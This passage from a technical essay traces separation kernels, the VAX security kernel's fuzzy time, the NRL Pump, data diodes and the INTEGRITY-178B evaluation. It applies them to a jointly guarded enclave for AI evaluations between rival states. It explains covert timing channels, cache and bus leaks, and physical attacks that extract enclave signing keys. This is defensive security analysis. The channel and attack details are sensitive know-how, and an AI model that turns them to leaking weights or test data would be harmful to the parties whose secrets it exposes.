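3. The maker of each component that shares out hardware, such as the kernel, shows that it keeps its users separate.
4. The assembler shows that these components, as configured, enforce the layout of boxes and arrows.

The reasoning in step 2 can be valid even when it looks circular. Component A may be guaranteed to send well-formed messages as long as it receives them from B, and B as long as it receives them from A. The argument can work because neither component can be the first to send a bad message. But it assumes that A and B affect each other only through the known channels, which the separation kernel has to ensure.

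Rushby thought that informal reasoning of this sort could support medium assurance for the encryption device, about level 4 or 5 of the seven levels in the Common Criteria, the international standard for security evaluation. He considered a fully formal argument feasible but challenging, especially if it had to include a measurement of the leak through the bypass. He also noted that the Common Criteria did not approve this kind of compositional evaluation.

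Levin, Irvine and colleagues (2007), in *Analysis of Three Multilevel Security Architectures*, found a weakness in the approach itself. A traditional security kernel has its policy built in, so evaluators check the policy once. A separation kernel enforces whatever policy is in its configuration file, so someone has to check the file for every system and after every change. The version of MILS they examined also routed all messages between partitions through one trusted component, which was a single point of failure. They were comparing MILS with their own design, but their point about configuration is sound. In the enclave, a single wrong entry in the file could connect the evaluator's partition to the outside world, even if the kernel had no flaws.

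A later European project, certMILS, put part of the scheme into practice. *Security Certification of Cyber Physical Systems for Critical Infrastructure*, by Hohenegger, Krummeck and colleagues, reports that three pilot systems, for an electricity grid, a railway and a subway, reused the Common Criteria certification of one separation kernel. Evaluators still had to examine each system's configuration. The grid controller, for example, had its control network in one partition and its web access in another, and evaluators ran attacks to confirm that nothing could cross between them. The pilots protected equipment against outside attackers and did not test whether two hostile owners could share a machine.

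Compositional certification also needs certifiers that every user trusts. Around 2010, DeLong complained in *An Evaluation and Certification Scheme for MILS* that national certification bodies differed in how they handled high-assurance products and in whether they accepted one another's results. Twenty-five countries recognized each other's Common Criteria certificates, but only up to assurance level 4, while ten European countries did so up to level 7. DeLong proposed that The Open Group, an industry standards body, certify MILS products independently of governments.

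Rival states might not accept that body either, but they would not have to if each could examine the shared software directly. The kernel, its configuration and the result checker might total a few thousand lines, and both states could read them without either revealing its model or its tests.

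## The VAX security kernel and leaks through shared hardware

Even if two states read every line of a small kernel and agreed that it was correct, the programs it separates could still signal to each other through the hardware they share. Engineers at Digital Equipment Corporation met this problem in the 1980s while building a security kernel for the company's VAX computers. They found a way to slow this signalling, but Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 before selling it.

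### Whole operating systems in partitions

Digital was aiming for class A1, the highest rating in the *Orange Book*, the Defense Department's 1983 criteria for secure computers. The ratings ran from C1 and C2, for ordinary commercial systems, through B1, B2 and B3 to A1. An A1 system needed a mathematical specification of its design and proofs that the design obeyed a security policy. The NSA's National Computer Security Center evaluated the systems.

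The VAX kernel was a *virtual machine monitor*, a program that makes one computer behave like several. Each virtual machine ran a complete copy of VMS or ULTRIX, Digital's two operating systems. The kernel labeled each virtual machine and applied the Bell-LaPadula rules to it.

Karger, Zurko and colleagues write in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that Digital chose this design largely because of cost. The alternative was a kernel with a layer on top that imitated VMS, so that customers' programs would still run. That layer would have cost about as much to develop as VMS, and Digital would have had to revise it whenever VMS changed. Digital's design instead imitated the processor, which is simpler to reproduce and changes less often.

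Even so, the engineers had to rewrite the VAX processor's microcode, the built-in program that carries out its instructions, because some instructions could reveal privileged information without alerting the kernel. They also had to fit the four privilege levels that VMS used into three, because the kernel needed the most privileged level for itself.

An intruder could take over the operating system in one virtual machine without endangering the kernel. At worst, the intruder could affect other virtual machines that shared a disk with that one. The kernel was also fast enough for daily work. About 40 engineers and managers used it on a typical day, and the team did all its programming in virtual machines running on the kernel.

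The VAX security kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, roughly ten times the size of the separation kernels that Rushby describes. Its top-level specification, which the team never finished, would have exceeded 12,000 lines.

### The cancellation

Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a prototype running by 1984, but full field tests with outside users did not begin until late 1989. The tests went well, and the team expected an A1 rating. The Center was still analyzing the design in 1990, so no outside evaluator ever gave a verdict on the finished kernel.

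*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) attributes the cancellation to an insufficient market. Lipner was the manager responsible for the decision, and some colleagues thought there were enough buyers, but other evidence supports his explanation. Honeywell's SCOMP, an earlier A1 system, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version. Lipner's table lists 76 Orange Book evaluations between 1984 and 1998, only four of them at A1.

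The kernel had also become outdated during development. It ran on VAX models that were slow and expensive compared with Digital's newest ones, and it did not support Ethernet, the standard local network. It was built for many users sharing one computer, but customers were moving to workstations. US export controls would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. Two decades later, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) still drew on the design for advice about access control, layering, minimization and verification.

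Chip makers release a new generation of AI hardware every year or two, so a machine for AI evaluations that took nine years to develop would be too old for current models by the time it was finished. The US government restricted exports of these designs partly because secure computers in foreign hands make intelligence gathering harder, but two rivals sharing an enclave would each need the complete design.

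### Signalling by slowing the hardware

Some VAX computers had several processors that accessed shared memory over a *bus*, a common set of wires. When two processors need the bus at once, each waits longer.

Gray explains in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel* how bus contention becomes a covert channel. Suppose one processor runs a Secret virtual machine containing a Trojan horse and another runs an Unclassified one. In each millisecond, the Trojan horse either floods the bus with requests or makes none. The Unclassified program makes requests steadily and times them. If its requests are slow during a given millisecond, it records a one, and otherwise a zero, so the Trojan horse can send it 1,000 bits per second.

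Neither program accesses the other's memory, so the kernel's access rules do not block the channel. Rushby's proof of separability would not reveal it, because the proof's conditions do not cover time. The kernel also cannot forbid heavy use of the bus, since legitimate programs need it.

### Fuzzy time

The receiving program needs a clock to detect a slowdown, so Digital reduced the accuracy of every clock available to programs. Hu (1992), a Digital engineer, called this set of techniques *fuzzy time*.

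The kernel intercepts each event that a program could use as a clock, such as a timer signal or the completion of a disk transfer. It holds the event until the next tick of a clock that ticks at random intervals averaging 20 milliseconds. It also rounds the time of day it gives programs to the nearest tenth of a second.

A receiver then gets about 50 readings per second instead of 1,000. The sender could compensate by using many levels of bus traffic, but *n* levels carry only log₂ *n* bits per reading. Getting back to 1,000 bits per second would require 20 bits per reading, which means more than a million distinguishable levels. Each processor also has its own random clock, so the sender does not know when the receiver's next interval begins.

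Digital's analysts wrote a sending and a receiving program, ran them on the real system and measured a rate of less than 10 bits per second between them. Gray pointed out that such a test proves only that the channel can carry at least the measured rate; a better pair of programs might send data faster. In the analysts' benchmarks, fuzzy time used 5 to 6 percent of processor capacity.

A true upper limit is the channel's *capacity*:

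*C* = lim (1000/*t*) · max *I*(*X*ₜ; *Y*ₜ), as *t* → ∞

Here *X*ₜ is everything the sender does in *t* milliseconds and *Y*ₜ is everything the receiver observes. *I* is the number of bits the observations reveal about the sender's actions, and the maximum is over all the ways the sender could choose those actions. The calculation has to consider whole sequences because each reading depends on when the last tick came. A sender that switches between flooding and silence has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences in a tenth of a second. Gray and Hu both concluded that the calculation was intractable.

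Trostle (1993) later analyzed a mathematical model of a fuzzy time system with the same 20-millisecond average and predicted a channel of roughly 50 bits per second. Trostle proposed several remedies, including a redesign of the scheduler, which decides which program runs next. The prediction did not come from a test on a VAX, but it suggests Digital's analysts could have missed a faster channel.

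Fuzzy time had other drawbacks that the benchmarks did not measure. A disk request waits for one tick and the reply waits for another, which slows databases. Control systems that need precise time cannot use it. Fuzzy time also requires many random numbers, and Digital settled for lower-quality ones to get enough. Anyone who could predict them could undo much of the protection.

Gray proposed switching the bus at random between a partitioned mode and a faster mode that leaks. The designer can then calculate how much leakage each gain in speed adds. Keeping the bus in the partitioned mode closes the channel completely.

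### Tolerable rates and the size of a secret

The Orange Book called a covert channel faster than 100 bits per second "high" because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It considered channels below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings. That threshold is stricter than the limit of 10 bits per second that Weissman and Levin reported, and Digital's measurement did not show that fuzzy time met the Orange Book's threshold.

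Designers had to measure or estimate the maximum rate of every channel they found. *The Rainbow Books*, the US government's series of computer security guides, give a simple formula:

*B* = 1 / (*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ + 2*T*꜀)

*T*ₛ is the time the sender takes to set a signal, *T*ᵣ the time the receiver takes to read it, and *T*꜀ the time the computer takes to switch between them. For example, the operating system Secure Xenix has a fixed-size table of files in use. A sender can fill the table or free a place in it, and a receiver can tell whether it is full by trying to open a file. On an IBM personal computer, setting took 3.05 milliseconds on average, reading 12.1 and each switch 3. With two switches, one bit took 21.15 milliseconds, so the channel carried about 47 bits per second. If every operation ran ten times faster, the rate would be ten times higher.

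The guides advised designers to consider the combined effect of several channels, but the Orange Book did not require it. Twenty channels that each leak just under 1 bit per second could together leak almost 20 bits per second.

How much harm a given rate does depends on the size of the secret. The table assumes a channel that runs without errors or interruptions:

| Secret | 1 bit per second | 10 bits per second | 100 bits per second | 1,000 bits per second |
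|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key, 256 bits | 4 minutes | 26 seconds | 3 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| RECON record, 300 characters | 40 minutes | 4 minutes | 24 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1,000 test questions of 500 characters | 46 days | 5 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |
| Model weights, 1 trillion bytes | 250,000 years | 25,000 years | 2,500 years | 250 years |

Weights that look safe at these speeds may not be safe on modern processors, where researchers have measured channels through the caches at more than a million bits per second. At that rate, a trillion bytes would take about three months to leak. A thief may need to leak only a key. If the model owner delivers the weights encrypted, whoever operates the computer can keep a copy and use a leaked key to decrypt the whole model. Even a channel slow enough to be acceptable under the Orange Book could carry the key in under five minutes.

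### Processor flaws and time protection

In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in how processors run instructions early by predicting what a program will do next. The processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces remain in its caches. A program could time its own memory accesses to infer data that it had no permission to read. Spectre affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm, while Meltdown mainly affected Intel's. These were side channels, because they required no Trojan horse on the victim's side. In August 2018, researchers showed that a related flaw, Foreshadow, exposed the contents of Intel's SGX enclaves and the keys that the chips use to prove what code they run.

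The manufacturers issued microcode updates, operating system developers added further protections, and later chips included hardware changes. Some of the fixes slowed computers noticeably. Browser makers also reduced the precision of the clocks that web pages could use, much as Digital had done for virtual machines. But researchers had already shown that a web page could tell time in other ways, such as from video subtitles, which a browser can display at intervals of a thousandth of a second.

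In 2019, a group led by Gernot Heiser at the University of New South Wales took a different approach called *time protection*, which aims to stop one partition from affecting another's timing, so that accurate clocks can be used safely. The group built it into seL4, a small kernel whose developers had already proved that its code meets its specification. Each partition gets its own share of the large common cache and its own copy of the kernel. At every switch between partitions, the kernel clears the smaller caches and then waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals no information.

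In tests on Intel and Arm processors, these measures closed or greatly reduced the channels that the group examined, and typical benchmark programs slowed by only a few percent. Small leaks remained where the kernel had no way to clear the processor's internal state. In 2021, Heiser and researchers at ETH Zurich added a single instruction for clearing this state to an open-source processor and used it to close all five channels they tested. Commercial chip makers would have to add something similar before a kernel could close these channels on their processors.

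Time protection did not solve Digital's original problem. Heiser's group did not try to stop leaks through the memory bus between programs running at the same time, because commercial processors had no adequate way to divide the bus between them.

### Physical attacks on enclaves

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) relies on an enclave's isolation and memory encryption to protect a confidential model and confidential tests from an attacker with physical access.

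In October 2025, three research teams announced attacks that defeat this protection in widely used server products:

- Battering RAM exposed data in Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP enclaves on servers with DDR4 memory. The equipment cost about $50. AMD had fixed an earlier attack of this kind, BadRAM, with a firmware update, but the update did not stop the new one.
- WireTap recovered the secret key that an Intel SGX chip uses to sign its fingerprints, also on DDR4 servers, with equipment costing less than $1,000.
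- TEE.fail did the same on newer servers with DDR5 memory, and affected Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. The team also used stolen keys to undermine the protection of AI work on Nvidia chips, so that a job could appear to be running in a secure environment when it was not.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to resist physical attacks of this sort. That may be reasonable when the machine is held by a cloud company that guards its buildings and has a reputation to lose, but it is much less reasonable when a government has the machine on its own territory and wants the secrets inside.

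A stolen signing key is more damaging than a slow leak. Its holder can sign a false fingerprint, and the other party will then send its secrets to a program it never approved.

Rivals could repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers to reduce their dependence on any one of them. Schnabl and colleagues point out that each party can then believe the result from whichever enclave it trusts, but the model and the tests have to be present in all of them, so one broken enclave is enough to leak both. Using both an American chip and a Chinese chip could therefore make a score more convincing but the weights less safe.

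### Dividing the hardware between rivals

If the model owner also controls another program on the same computer, perhaps as another customer of the same cloud service, the serving code can signal the test questions to that program. The model owner also faces the risk that the harness will learn about the model by timing the hardware it shares with the serving code.

The parties could take turns on the hardware. *The Rainbow Books* describe a mode in which programs run at the same time only if they have the same security level. This makes leaks through the bus harmless, but if every waiting program has a different level, all processors except one are idle. Idle processors would matter less in an evaluation, because the harness has little to do while the model is answering. If a batch of 1,000 questions takes between 40 and 60 minutes, the kernel could always reserve 60 minutes and clear the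 caches afterward. The duration would then reveal nothing, and at most a third of the reserved time would be wasted.

Padding would slow tests of AI agents, because the harness has to respond after each step. If a step usually takes 10 seconds but sometimes takes 60, a kernel that pads every step to 60 seconds lengthens a 200-step test from about 33 minutes to 200 minutes.

Giving each party its own processor cores avoids this delay and removes leaks through the small caches inside each core, but not through the large shared cache or the memory bus. Digital's bus channel, for example, ran between programs on separate processors.

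Using separate computers, as Rushby first assumed, also avoids those leaks. The extra machine need not be expensive, since a harness can usually run on an ordinary server while the model runs on the AI chips. Messages on the cable between the machines, including acknowledgments, can still leak information through their content and timing, but both parties can monitor a cable far more easily than the inside of a processor.

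Using separate computers doesn't prevent physical attacks, so neither state could let the other keep the machines unsupervised. A jointly guarded site would reduce that risk, but it would need permanent staff from both sides and be less convenient than a commercial cloud. The parties would also have to agree on what happens to the hardware afterward. The model's computer will have held both the weights and the test questions, so neither side could let the other take it home. They could keep it under guard for later tests or destroy its memory and storage. Either option could be expensive, since a single server with eight AI chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

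## The NRL Pump and one-way links

Separate computers still have to exchange messages, and even a harmless reply can leak information through its timing. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they wanted to copy data from a low-security database to a high-security one. They designed the Pump, which confirms each delivery to the low side while limiting what the high side can signal back.

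The NRL team had given up on general-purpose systems like Digital's. In *Design and Assurance Strategy for the NRL Pump* (1997), Kang, Moore and Moskowitz write that 20 years of work had produced only a handful of high-assurance multilevel computers, which users rarely put into operation. They proposed using ordinary commercial computers at each level, with small trusted devices between them.

Navy ships moved data from lower to higher classification levels by hand. *Metric Methodology for the Creation of Environments and Processes* (Holmgren and Rich, 2003) describes how a sailor preparing a Top Secret briefing would copy files from the Unclassified and Secret computers onto disks and carry them to the Top Secret computer. Each disk then became Top Secret, and a sailor who mistakenly put it back into a lower-level computer caused a security violation.

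### The acknowledgment channel

The Bell-LaPadula rules allow data to flow from low to high. But a sender that gets no reply cannot tell whether a message arrived, and may send data faster than the receiver can store it. In 1993, Kang and Moskowitz wrote in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* that communication is unreliable without acknowledgments but can be insecure with them.

The acknowledgment can be a fixed message that only confirms receipt, but the high side still controls when it leaves. A Trojan horse there can delay some acknowledgments more than others, and an accomplice on the low side can time them.

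Suppose the accomplice can tell eight delays apart without error. Each acknowledgment then carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and 100 acknowledgments per second carry 300 bits per second. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in under a second, while a one-terabyte model would take about 850 years to leak.

The tolerable rate therefore depends on the smallest secret worth stealing. During a ten-day evaluation, a channel would need more than 9 million bits per second to leak the whole model, but only about one bit per hour to leak the delivery key. No fixed threshold, such as the Orange Book's 1 bit per second, suits both. Removing the small secret may be easier than slowing the channel. If the model owner takes the weights to a guarded site on a disk, instead of sending them encrypted over a network, there is no delivery key to steal.

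A channel's capacity is also a long-run average, which can mislead when the secret is short. A channel might take one second to leak its first bit, two seconds for the next, then four, and so on. Its average rate would fall toward zero, yet it would leak ten bits in about 17 minutes, enough to reveal which of 1,000 topics a test covers. In *Covert Channels*, Moskowitz and Kang argued that capacity alone is an insufficient measure of the threat and proposed a "small message criterion" to supplement it.

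### Data diodes

A data diode avoids the problem by having no return path. An ordinary fiber-optic link has a transmitter and a receiver at each end. Builders often make a diode by removing the transmitter from one end and the receiver from the other, as *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (2021) explains. Malicious software at the receiving end then has no light source to send data back with.

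Most network software expects replies, however. TCP, the standard internet protocol for reliable delivery, resends any data that the receiver does not acknowledge. Diode systems therefore place a proxy computer on each side. The first proxy acknowledges the sender's data and converts it for the one-way trip. The second passes the data to its destination and keeps the destination's replies off the one-way link. The acknowledgments that the sender receives confirm only that the data reached the first proxy.

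If a packet is lost between the proxies, the second proxy cannot request it again. Some diode software therefore uses *forward error correction*, sending extra packets that the receiver can use to rebuild lost ones. In a simple version, the sender combines every ten packets bit by bit into an eleventh. The receiver can then rebuild any one lost packet from the other ten, but it cannot recover two.

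*Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) describes tests that sent terabytes of data through a diode made from ordinary network equipment. Slowing the transfer sometimes made it less reliable. Larger packets helped on Linux computers but could cause more losses on Macs. A diode's owner therefore has to test the computers on each side. Home-built diodes are attractive partly because some commercial ones cost more than $100,000.

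Even rare packet loss would matter for an AI model. One terabyte fills about 700 million packets of 1,400 bytes, so losing one packet in a million would leave about 700 gaps in the weights. The receiving computer could detect the damage by hashing the file, but it could not report it through the diode.

The right direction for a diode depends on what its owner fears. A military diode usually points into the secret network, so that secrets cannot leave. An electricity company may point one out of its control network, so that engineers elsewhere can monitor the equipment but intruders cannot send it commands. This does not keep the equipment's data secret.

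### How the Pump works

The Pump keeps the acknowledgments but loosens the connection between their timing and the high side's behavior:

1. A program on the low side sends a message to the Pump, which stores it in a buffer that survives a power failure.
2. The Pump forwards the message to the high side and measures how long the high side takes to acknowledge it.
3. From the last *m* of these response times, the Pump calculates a moving average.
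4. For each message it has stored, the Pump chooses a random delay based on the moving average. When the delay ends, it sends the low side an acknowledgment that contains no data from the high side.

The Pump may acknowledge a message to the low side before the high side has received it. But unlike a diode's first proxy, the Pump detects whether delivery succeeded and can deliver the message later if the connection fails.

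A buffer alone would not close the channel. If the Pump acknowledged every message immediately, a fast sender would soon fill the buffer. The Pump could then accept a new message only when the high side took an old one, so the high side would again control the timing of acknowledgments. The moving average slows the sender to roughly the high side's pace, and the random delays obscure individual response times.

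Suppose the low side sends one message at a time and a Trojan horse on the high side responds in either 10 or 20 milliseconds. With direct acknowledgments, the Trojan horse can send one bit per message, or about 67 bits per second. Now suppose a Pump averages the last 30 responses and draws its delays from an exponential distribution, a common model of random waiting times. The Trojan horse has to keep to one speed for 30 messages to bring the average fully to that speed. If the accomplice then times another 30 acknowledgments, it can guess the speed correctly about 97 percent of the time. Each bit now takes 60 messages, or about 0.9 seconds. At that rate, the Trojan horse could leak a 256-bit key, with some errors, in about four minutes, and a better code might be faster.

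The design also makes the remaining leak easier to examine. The 1997 version separates the software that talks to the low side from the software that talks to the high side. In normal operation, the two interact only through the message buffer, a count of the messages in it and the moving average. Messages only move upward through the buffer, so Kang and colleagues needed to analyze only the count and the average for downward leaks. Programs called wrappers translate between the Pump and ordinary applications. Secrecy does not depend on the wrappers, so users can change them without a new security analysis.

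*A network pump* (Kang, Moskowitz and Lee, 1996) extended the design to many senders and receivers, where the Pump must also share its capacity fairly and resist attempts to overload it.

### Remaining leaks

Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, including Kang and Moskowitz, modeled the Pump as a communication system with feedback in *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (2010) and derived an upper bound on the leak in certain situations. A later journal paper, *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump*, also derives an upper bound. The leak rate at a particular site depends on the traffic and the Pump's settings, so no single figure applies to every installation.

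*Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015) models the leak of a single secret bit, which the high side signals by choosing between two response times. Using more messages or a larger difference between the two times makes the low side more likely to guess the bit correctly, but it also slows the network, which might alert its administrators.

Sources disagree about whether the Pump delays honest users. Kang and Moskowitz wrote that it limits the channel without affecting the average acknowledgment delay, but *Covert channel detection using Information Theory* (2011) says the random delays impose a time penalty. Both can be right, depending on what the Pump is compared with. Its average delay may be no longer than with direct acknowledgments, but a plain buffer with free space could acknowledge each message at once.

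The high side can also signal by breaking its connection, because the Pump then has to notify the low side to stop sending. Kang and colleagues set a minimum time between reconnections, which limits this leak to roughly one bit per connection in each interval. With 20 connections and a ten-minute interval, a 256-bit key could leak in a little over two hours. That would take more than 100 broken connections, which the Pump's audit log would record. Holmgren and Rich therefore overstate the Pump's protection when they write in their thesis that it prevents a covert channel.

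### Approval and use

The Pump took about a decade to go from the first paper to finished hardware. Kang and colleagues planned to make the case for it with mathematical proofs, simulations, tests and explanations in plain English. They thought a formal proof might not convince a certifier unfamiliar with the method, a problem two rival states could also face.

In 2003, NRL was seeking certification for the Pump at level 5 of the Common Criteria. According to Holmgren and Rich, the Pump had no sponsor at the Navy's certification authority, which had not decided whether the fleet needed it. NRL also lacked a *protection profile*, a published set of security requirements that evaluators use to judge a type of product. Holmgren and Rich wrote one by adapting a draft for a mail guard. They warned that even if the Pump were certified for a generic setting, the Navy would still have to approve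 it for ships.

NRL completed the hardware in January 2004. It had one microprocessor for each side, joined by a shared memory. *The Pump*, a set of slides by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, reports that about 60 were in use at Defense Department sites, more than twice the number of original SCOMPs that Honeywell sold. Each cost military customers $3,000. The Navy had given the Pump a type accreditation, which approves a standard configuration for use at many sites, but it is unclear whether the Pump ever received the level 5 certificate. The team's lessons included the need for patient customers and for funding to get a device from research to certification.

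### One-way links in an evaluation

The Pump would be a poor fit for two rivals because it protects only one side's secrets. It also needs an administrator who is cleared for the high side's data and decides which programs may connect.

Diodes need no such administrator, but one diode is not enough for an evaluation that has to return a score. It can carry the tests into the enclave or the score out, but not both. The same problem arises inside the enclave, because questions have to reach the model and answers have to come back.

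The parties could instead arrange several jointly guarded computers in a chain. The first would send the evaluator's questions through a diode to the computer running the model. A second diode would carry the model's answers to a scoring computer that already had the correct answers, and a third would carry the score to the result checker. No computer would receive anything from one further along the chain, so there would be no acknowledgments to exploit. This would work for a fixed list of questions, which the first computer could send several times in case packets got lost, but not for tests of AI agents, where each new message depends on what the model has just done.

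Before anyone connected the computers, the model owner could load the weights over an ordinary cable, with acknowledgments, instead of through a diode, and check the hash. The model's computer would hold none of the evaluator's secrets at that stage, so the acknowledgments could not leak any. Both sides could then watch someone remove the cable.

Several proposed AI facilities include diodes, but a diode controls only the direction in which a message travels. The last diode in the chain would deliver a score even if test questions were hidden in it, so the parties would still need the result checker. The checker should also release the score at a fixed time.

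## INTEGRITY-178B and the withdrawn US standard for separation kernels

The NSA commissioned a protection profile for separation kernels, whereas the NRL team had none against which to certify the Pump. Work on the Separation Kernel Protection Profile began in 2003, and the agency issued version 1.03 in June 2007. Only one company, Green Hills Software of California, ever had a product pass an evaluation against it. The product was INTEGRITY-178B, an operating system for aircraft and other embedded systems. The NSA withdrew the profile in 2011.

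### What high robustness demanded

The NSA had analysts from Mitre and the Naval Postgraduate School write the protection profile. They aimed for *high robustness*, the top category on a Defense Department scale that rates both the strength of a protection and the evidence that it works. The seven evaluation assurance levels of the Common Criteria, EAL1 to EAL7, rate only the evidence. *Separation Kernel Protection Profile Revisited*, a 2010 paper by Levin, Nguyen and colleagues about their work on the profile, gives the example of a product that meets EAL7 but would not qualify as highly robust because its evaluation leaves out the hardware.

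The authors started from the requirements of EAL6, added some from EAL7 and wrote new ones for matters that the Common Criteria did not cover. The result, the Information Assurance Directorate's *U.S. Government Protection Profile for Separation Kernels in Environments Requiring High Robustness* (2007), went well beyond an ordinary evaluation in four areas:

- Formal model: the developer had to write the security policy as a mathematical model of the kernel's behavior at its interface with other programs.
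- Covert channels: the developer had to search systematically for channels between partitions, estimate the capacity of each and describe the worst way to exploit it. NSA evaluators then checked the analysis and tested parts of it themselves.
- Testing: the developer's tests had to reach down to the source code, which the Common Criteria required only at EAL7. Evaluators had to rerun every test, and the NSA had to try to break in.
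- Hardware: the processor and its board counted as part of the product. The developer had to supply complete specifications of their interfaces, including those that the kernel did not use.

The profile also contained the assumption that, if any covert channels remained, the programs running on the kernel were trustworthy enough, given the data they could reach, not to use them. An air force can satisfy this assumption by choosing its programs accordingly. The assumption would not hold between rivals sharing an enclave, because the serving code and the test harness come from parties who may want to use those channels.

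### Permission at two levels

The profile's central rule governs *flows*. A flow consists of a program *s*, a resource *r* such as a block of memory, and a mode *m*, either reading or writing. Under the original rule, from 2004, the kernel allowed a flow only if it had permission at two levels:

allowed(*s*, *r*, *m*) = [(*s*, *r*, *m*) ∈ *S*] ∧ [(*p*(*s*), *p*(*r*), *m*) ∈ *P*]

*S* is the list of permissions for individual programs, *P* is the list for whole partitions, and *p*(*s*) is the partition that contains *s*. The symbol ∧ means that both conditions must hold.

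The partition list is short enough for people to check. Suppose an enclave has four partitions, for the model, the tests, the result checker and the network connection. With two modes, there are 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 possible permissions between partitions. If each partition contains 50 programs and 50 resources, there are 200 × 200 × 2 = 80,000 at the program level. Under the original rule, no mistake among the 80,000 can open a path that the partition list forbids. Levin and colleagues valued the two levels because a security officer could understand the policy's outer limits from the partition list alone.

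In August 2006, the authors revised the rule because some vendors wanted to use only one level, so a system's configuration could now switch either one off. In September, the NSA told them to rewrite it in the style of ordinary file permissions, with three possible entries: allow, deny or blank. Any entry at the program level would override the partition level. The authors objected that this order of precedence seemed arbitrary, and that a profile should set out what a system must achieve, not how to build it. In October they submitted the final rule, which lies between the two:

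allowed = [*S* on → (*S* = allow ∨ (*S* = blank ∧ *P* = allow))] ∧ [*P* on → *P* = allow]

Here *S* and *P* are the entries for the flow at each level, ∨ means "or", and the arrow means that a condition applies only if that level is switched on. The table compares the outcomes, counting a blank under the original rule as no permission:

| Partition level | Program level | Original rule | Final rule, both levels on | Final rule, partition level off |
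|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow | Blank | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| Allow | Deny | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deny | Allow | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |
| Deny | Blank | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Suppose the partition list bans the test partition from writing to the network, but an entry left over from debugging lets the harness's logging tool do so. The kernel blocks the log if the partition level is on; otherwise the log goes out, along with anything the harness has recorded in it about the model's answers. Levin and colleagues add that the covert channel requirements would cover nothing without the partition policy, because they apply only to flows that violate it.

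They suggest that vendors make the original rule the default. The original rule allows nothing that the final rule blocks, so using it creates no new cases to analyze. Two rivals sharing a kernel would have good reason to insist on this default.

Another of the profile's rules determines which programs must be trusted. The system's owner chooses a loop-free set of flows between partitions. Any program that causes a flow outside this set must be trustworthy enough for all the data it can reach. An AI evaluation contains a loop, because questions go from the tests to the model and answers come back. One party would therefore have to trust the other's harness or serving code, but each party keeps its code secret from the other.

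The parties could avoid this by adding a small relay program that both can read, in its own partition. The model would send its answers to the relay, which would give them a fixed length and timing and pass them to the harness. Only the relay would then cause a flow outside the loop-free set. The chain of computers joined by diodes has no loop.

### The policy file

The profile covered the tools that prepare and load the kernel's configuration file, but not the choice of permissions in it. Checking that a particular file expressed the intended policy was "beyond the scope" of the evaluation. Levin and Irvine had criticized MILS for depending on such files, and they thought the two-level rule helped considerably with this problem.

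Two rivals would therefore have to agree on the file as well as the kernel. In INTEGRITY-178B, the file also assigns memory and clocks to each partition and determines when each one runs, so it affects leaks through timing. The enclave's fingerprint could cover the file so that neither party could swap it later. Anyone who read the file would learn a little, because the amount of memory set aside for the model hints at the model's size.

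### Evaluating INTEGRITY-178B

In August 2005, Green Hills Software (2005) announced that the commercial laboratory SAIC was evaluating INTEGRITY-178B against a draft of the profile. The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), an NSA-managed body that oversees US Common Criteria evaluations, supervised the work. NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2008) explains that the laboratory had to invent many of its methods because nobody had evaluated a product against such requirements before.

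Green Hills had automated all its tests and recorded which parts of the code they exercised, so it could check that they covered every instruction and branch. SAIC reran all the tests but added few of its own, mostly for the configuration tools, and finished in April 2008. An NSA team then attacked the kernel, partly with tools it had built, and concluded in August that the kernel could resist a highly capable attacker.

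The certificate covered one version of the software on one circuit board with one model of PowerPC processor. The kernel could eliminate most covert channels and slow the others below any chosen rate, with some loss of performance. But the manual did not explain how to calculate the rate from the settings. Most of that information was in Green Hills' covert channel report, which customers did not normally receive, although the company agreed to help them under contract. Rival states would need this report to work out whether the remaining leaks were too slow to endanger their secrets.

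Green Hills obtained a second certificate, for a newer version on the same board, in January 2011. In NIAP's *Validation Report Green Hills Software IN-ICR750-0402-GH01_Rel INTEGRITY-178B Separation Kernel* (2011), the validators warned that customers might turn on the processor's L2 cache for speed, with possibly serious effects on security. The evaluation had left the cache off, partly to prevent its use as a covert channel. NIAP also found that users might have to trust some of the other devices connected to the same bus, although in 2008 it had found that the kernel's security did not depend on them. An AI server needs both its caches and fast connections to its AI chips, so both caveats would apply to its normal operation.

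### The EAL6+ label

Green Hills advertised its product as EAL6+, meaning EAL6 with additional requirements, but SAIC found that the product "doesn't technically satisfy any evaluation assurance level". Route Fifty's *Integrity OS awarded first high-robustness evaluation* reported both in November 2008.

The conflict arose because an assurance level is a fixed package of requirements. The profile replaced some of these requirements with its own versions, so a product could pass a very demanding evaluation without formally reaching any level. Early drafts discussed claiming EAL6+, but the final version dropped the claim because the NSA had not approved any analysis showing that the new requirements were a legitimate addition to EAL6. One mention of "EAL6+" remains in the final text by mistake.

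When NIAP nevertheless credited the product with EAL6+, Levin and colleagues asked why. NIAP replied in December 2008 that the product's security specification "covers the intent of all EAL6 and some EAL7 requirements". The reply did not satisfy them, because nobody had published criteria for converting the new requirements into an EAL. The 2011 documents contain the same conflict. NIAP's *Common Criteria Certificate* (2011) gives the assurance level as "EAL 6+, High Robustness", while the validation report of the same date again states that the product meets no standard level.

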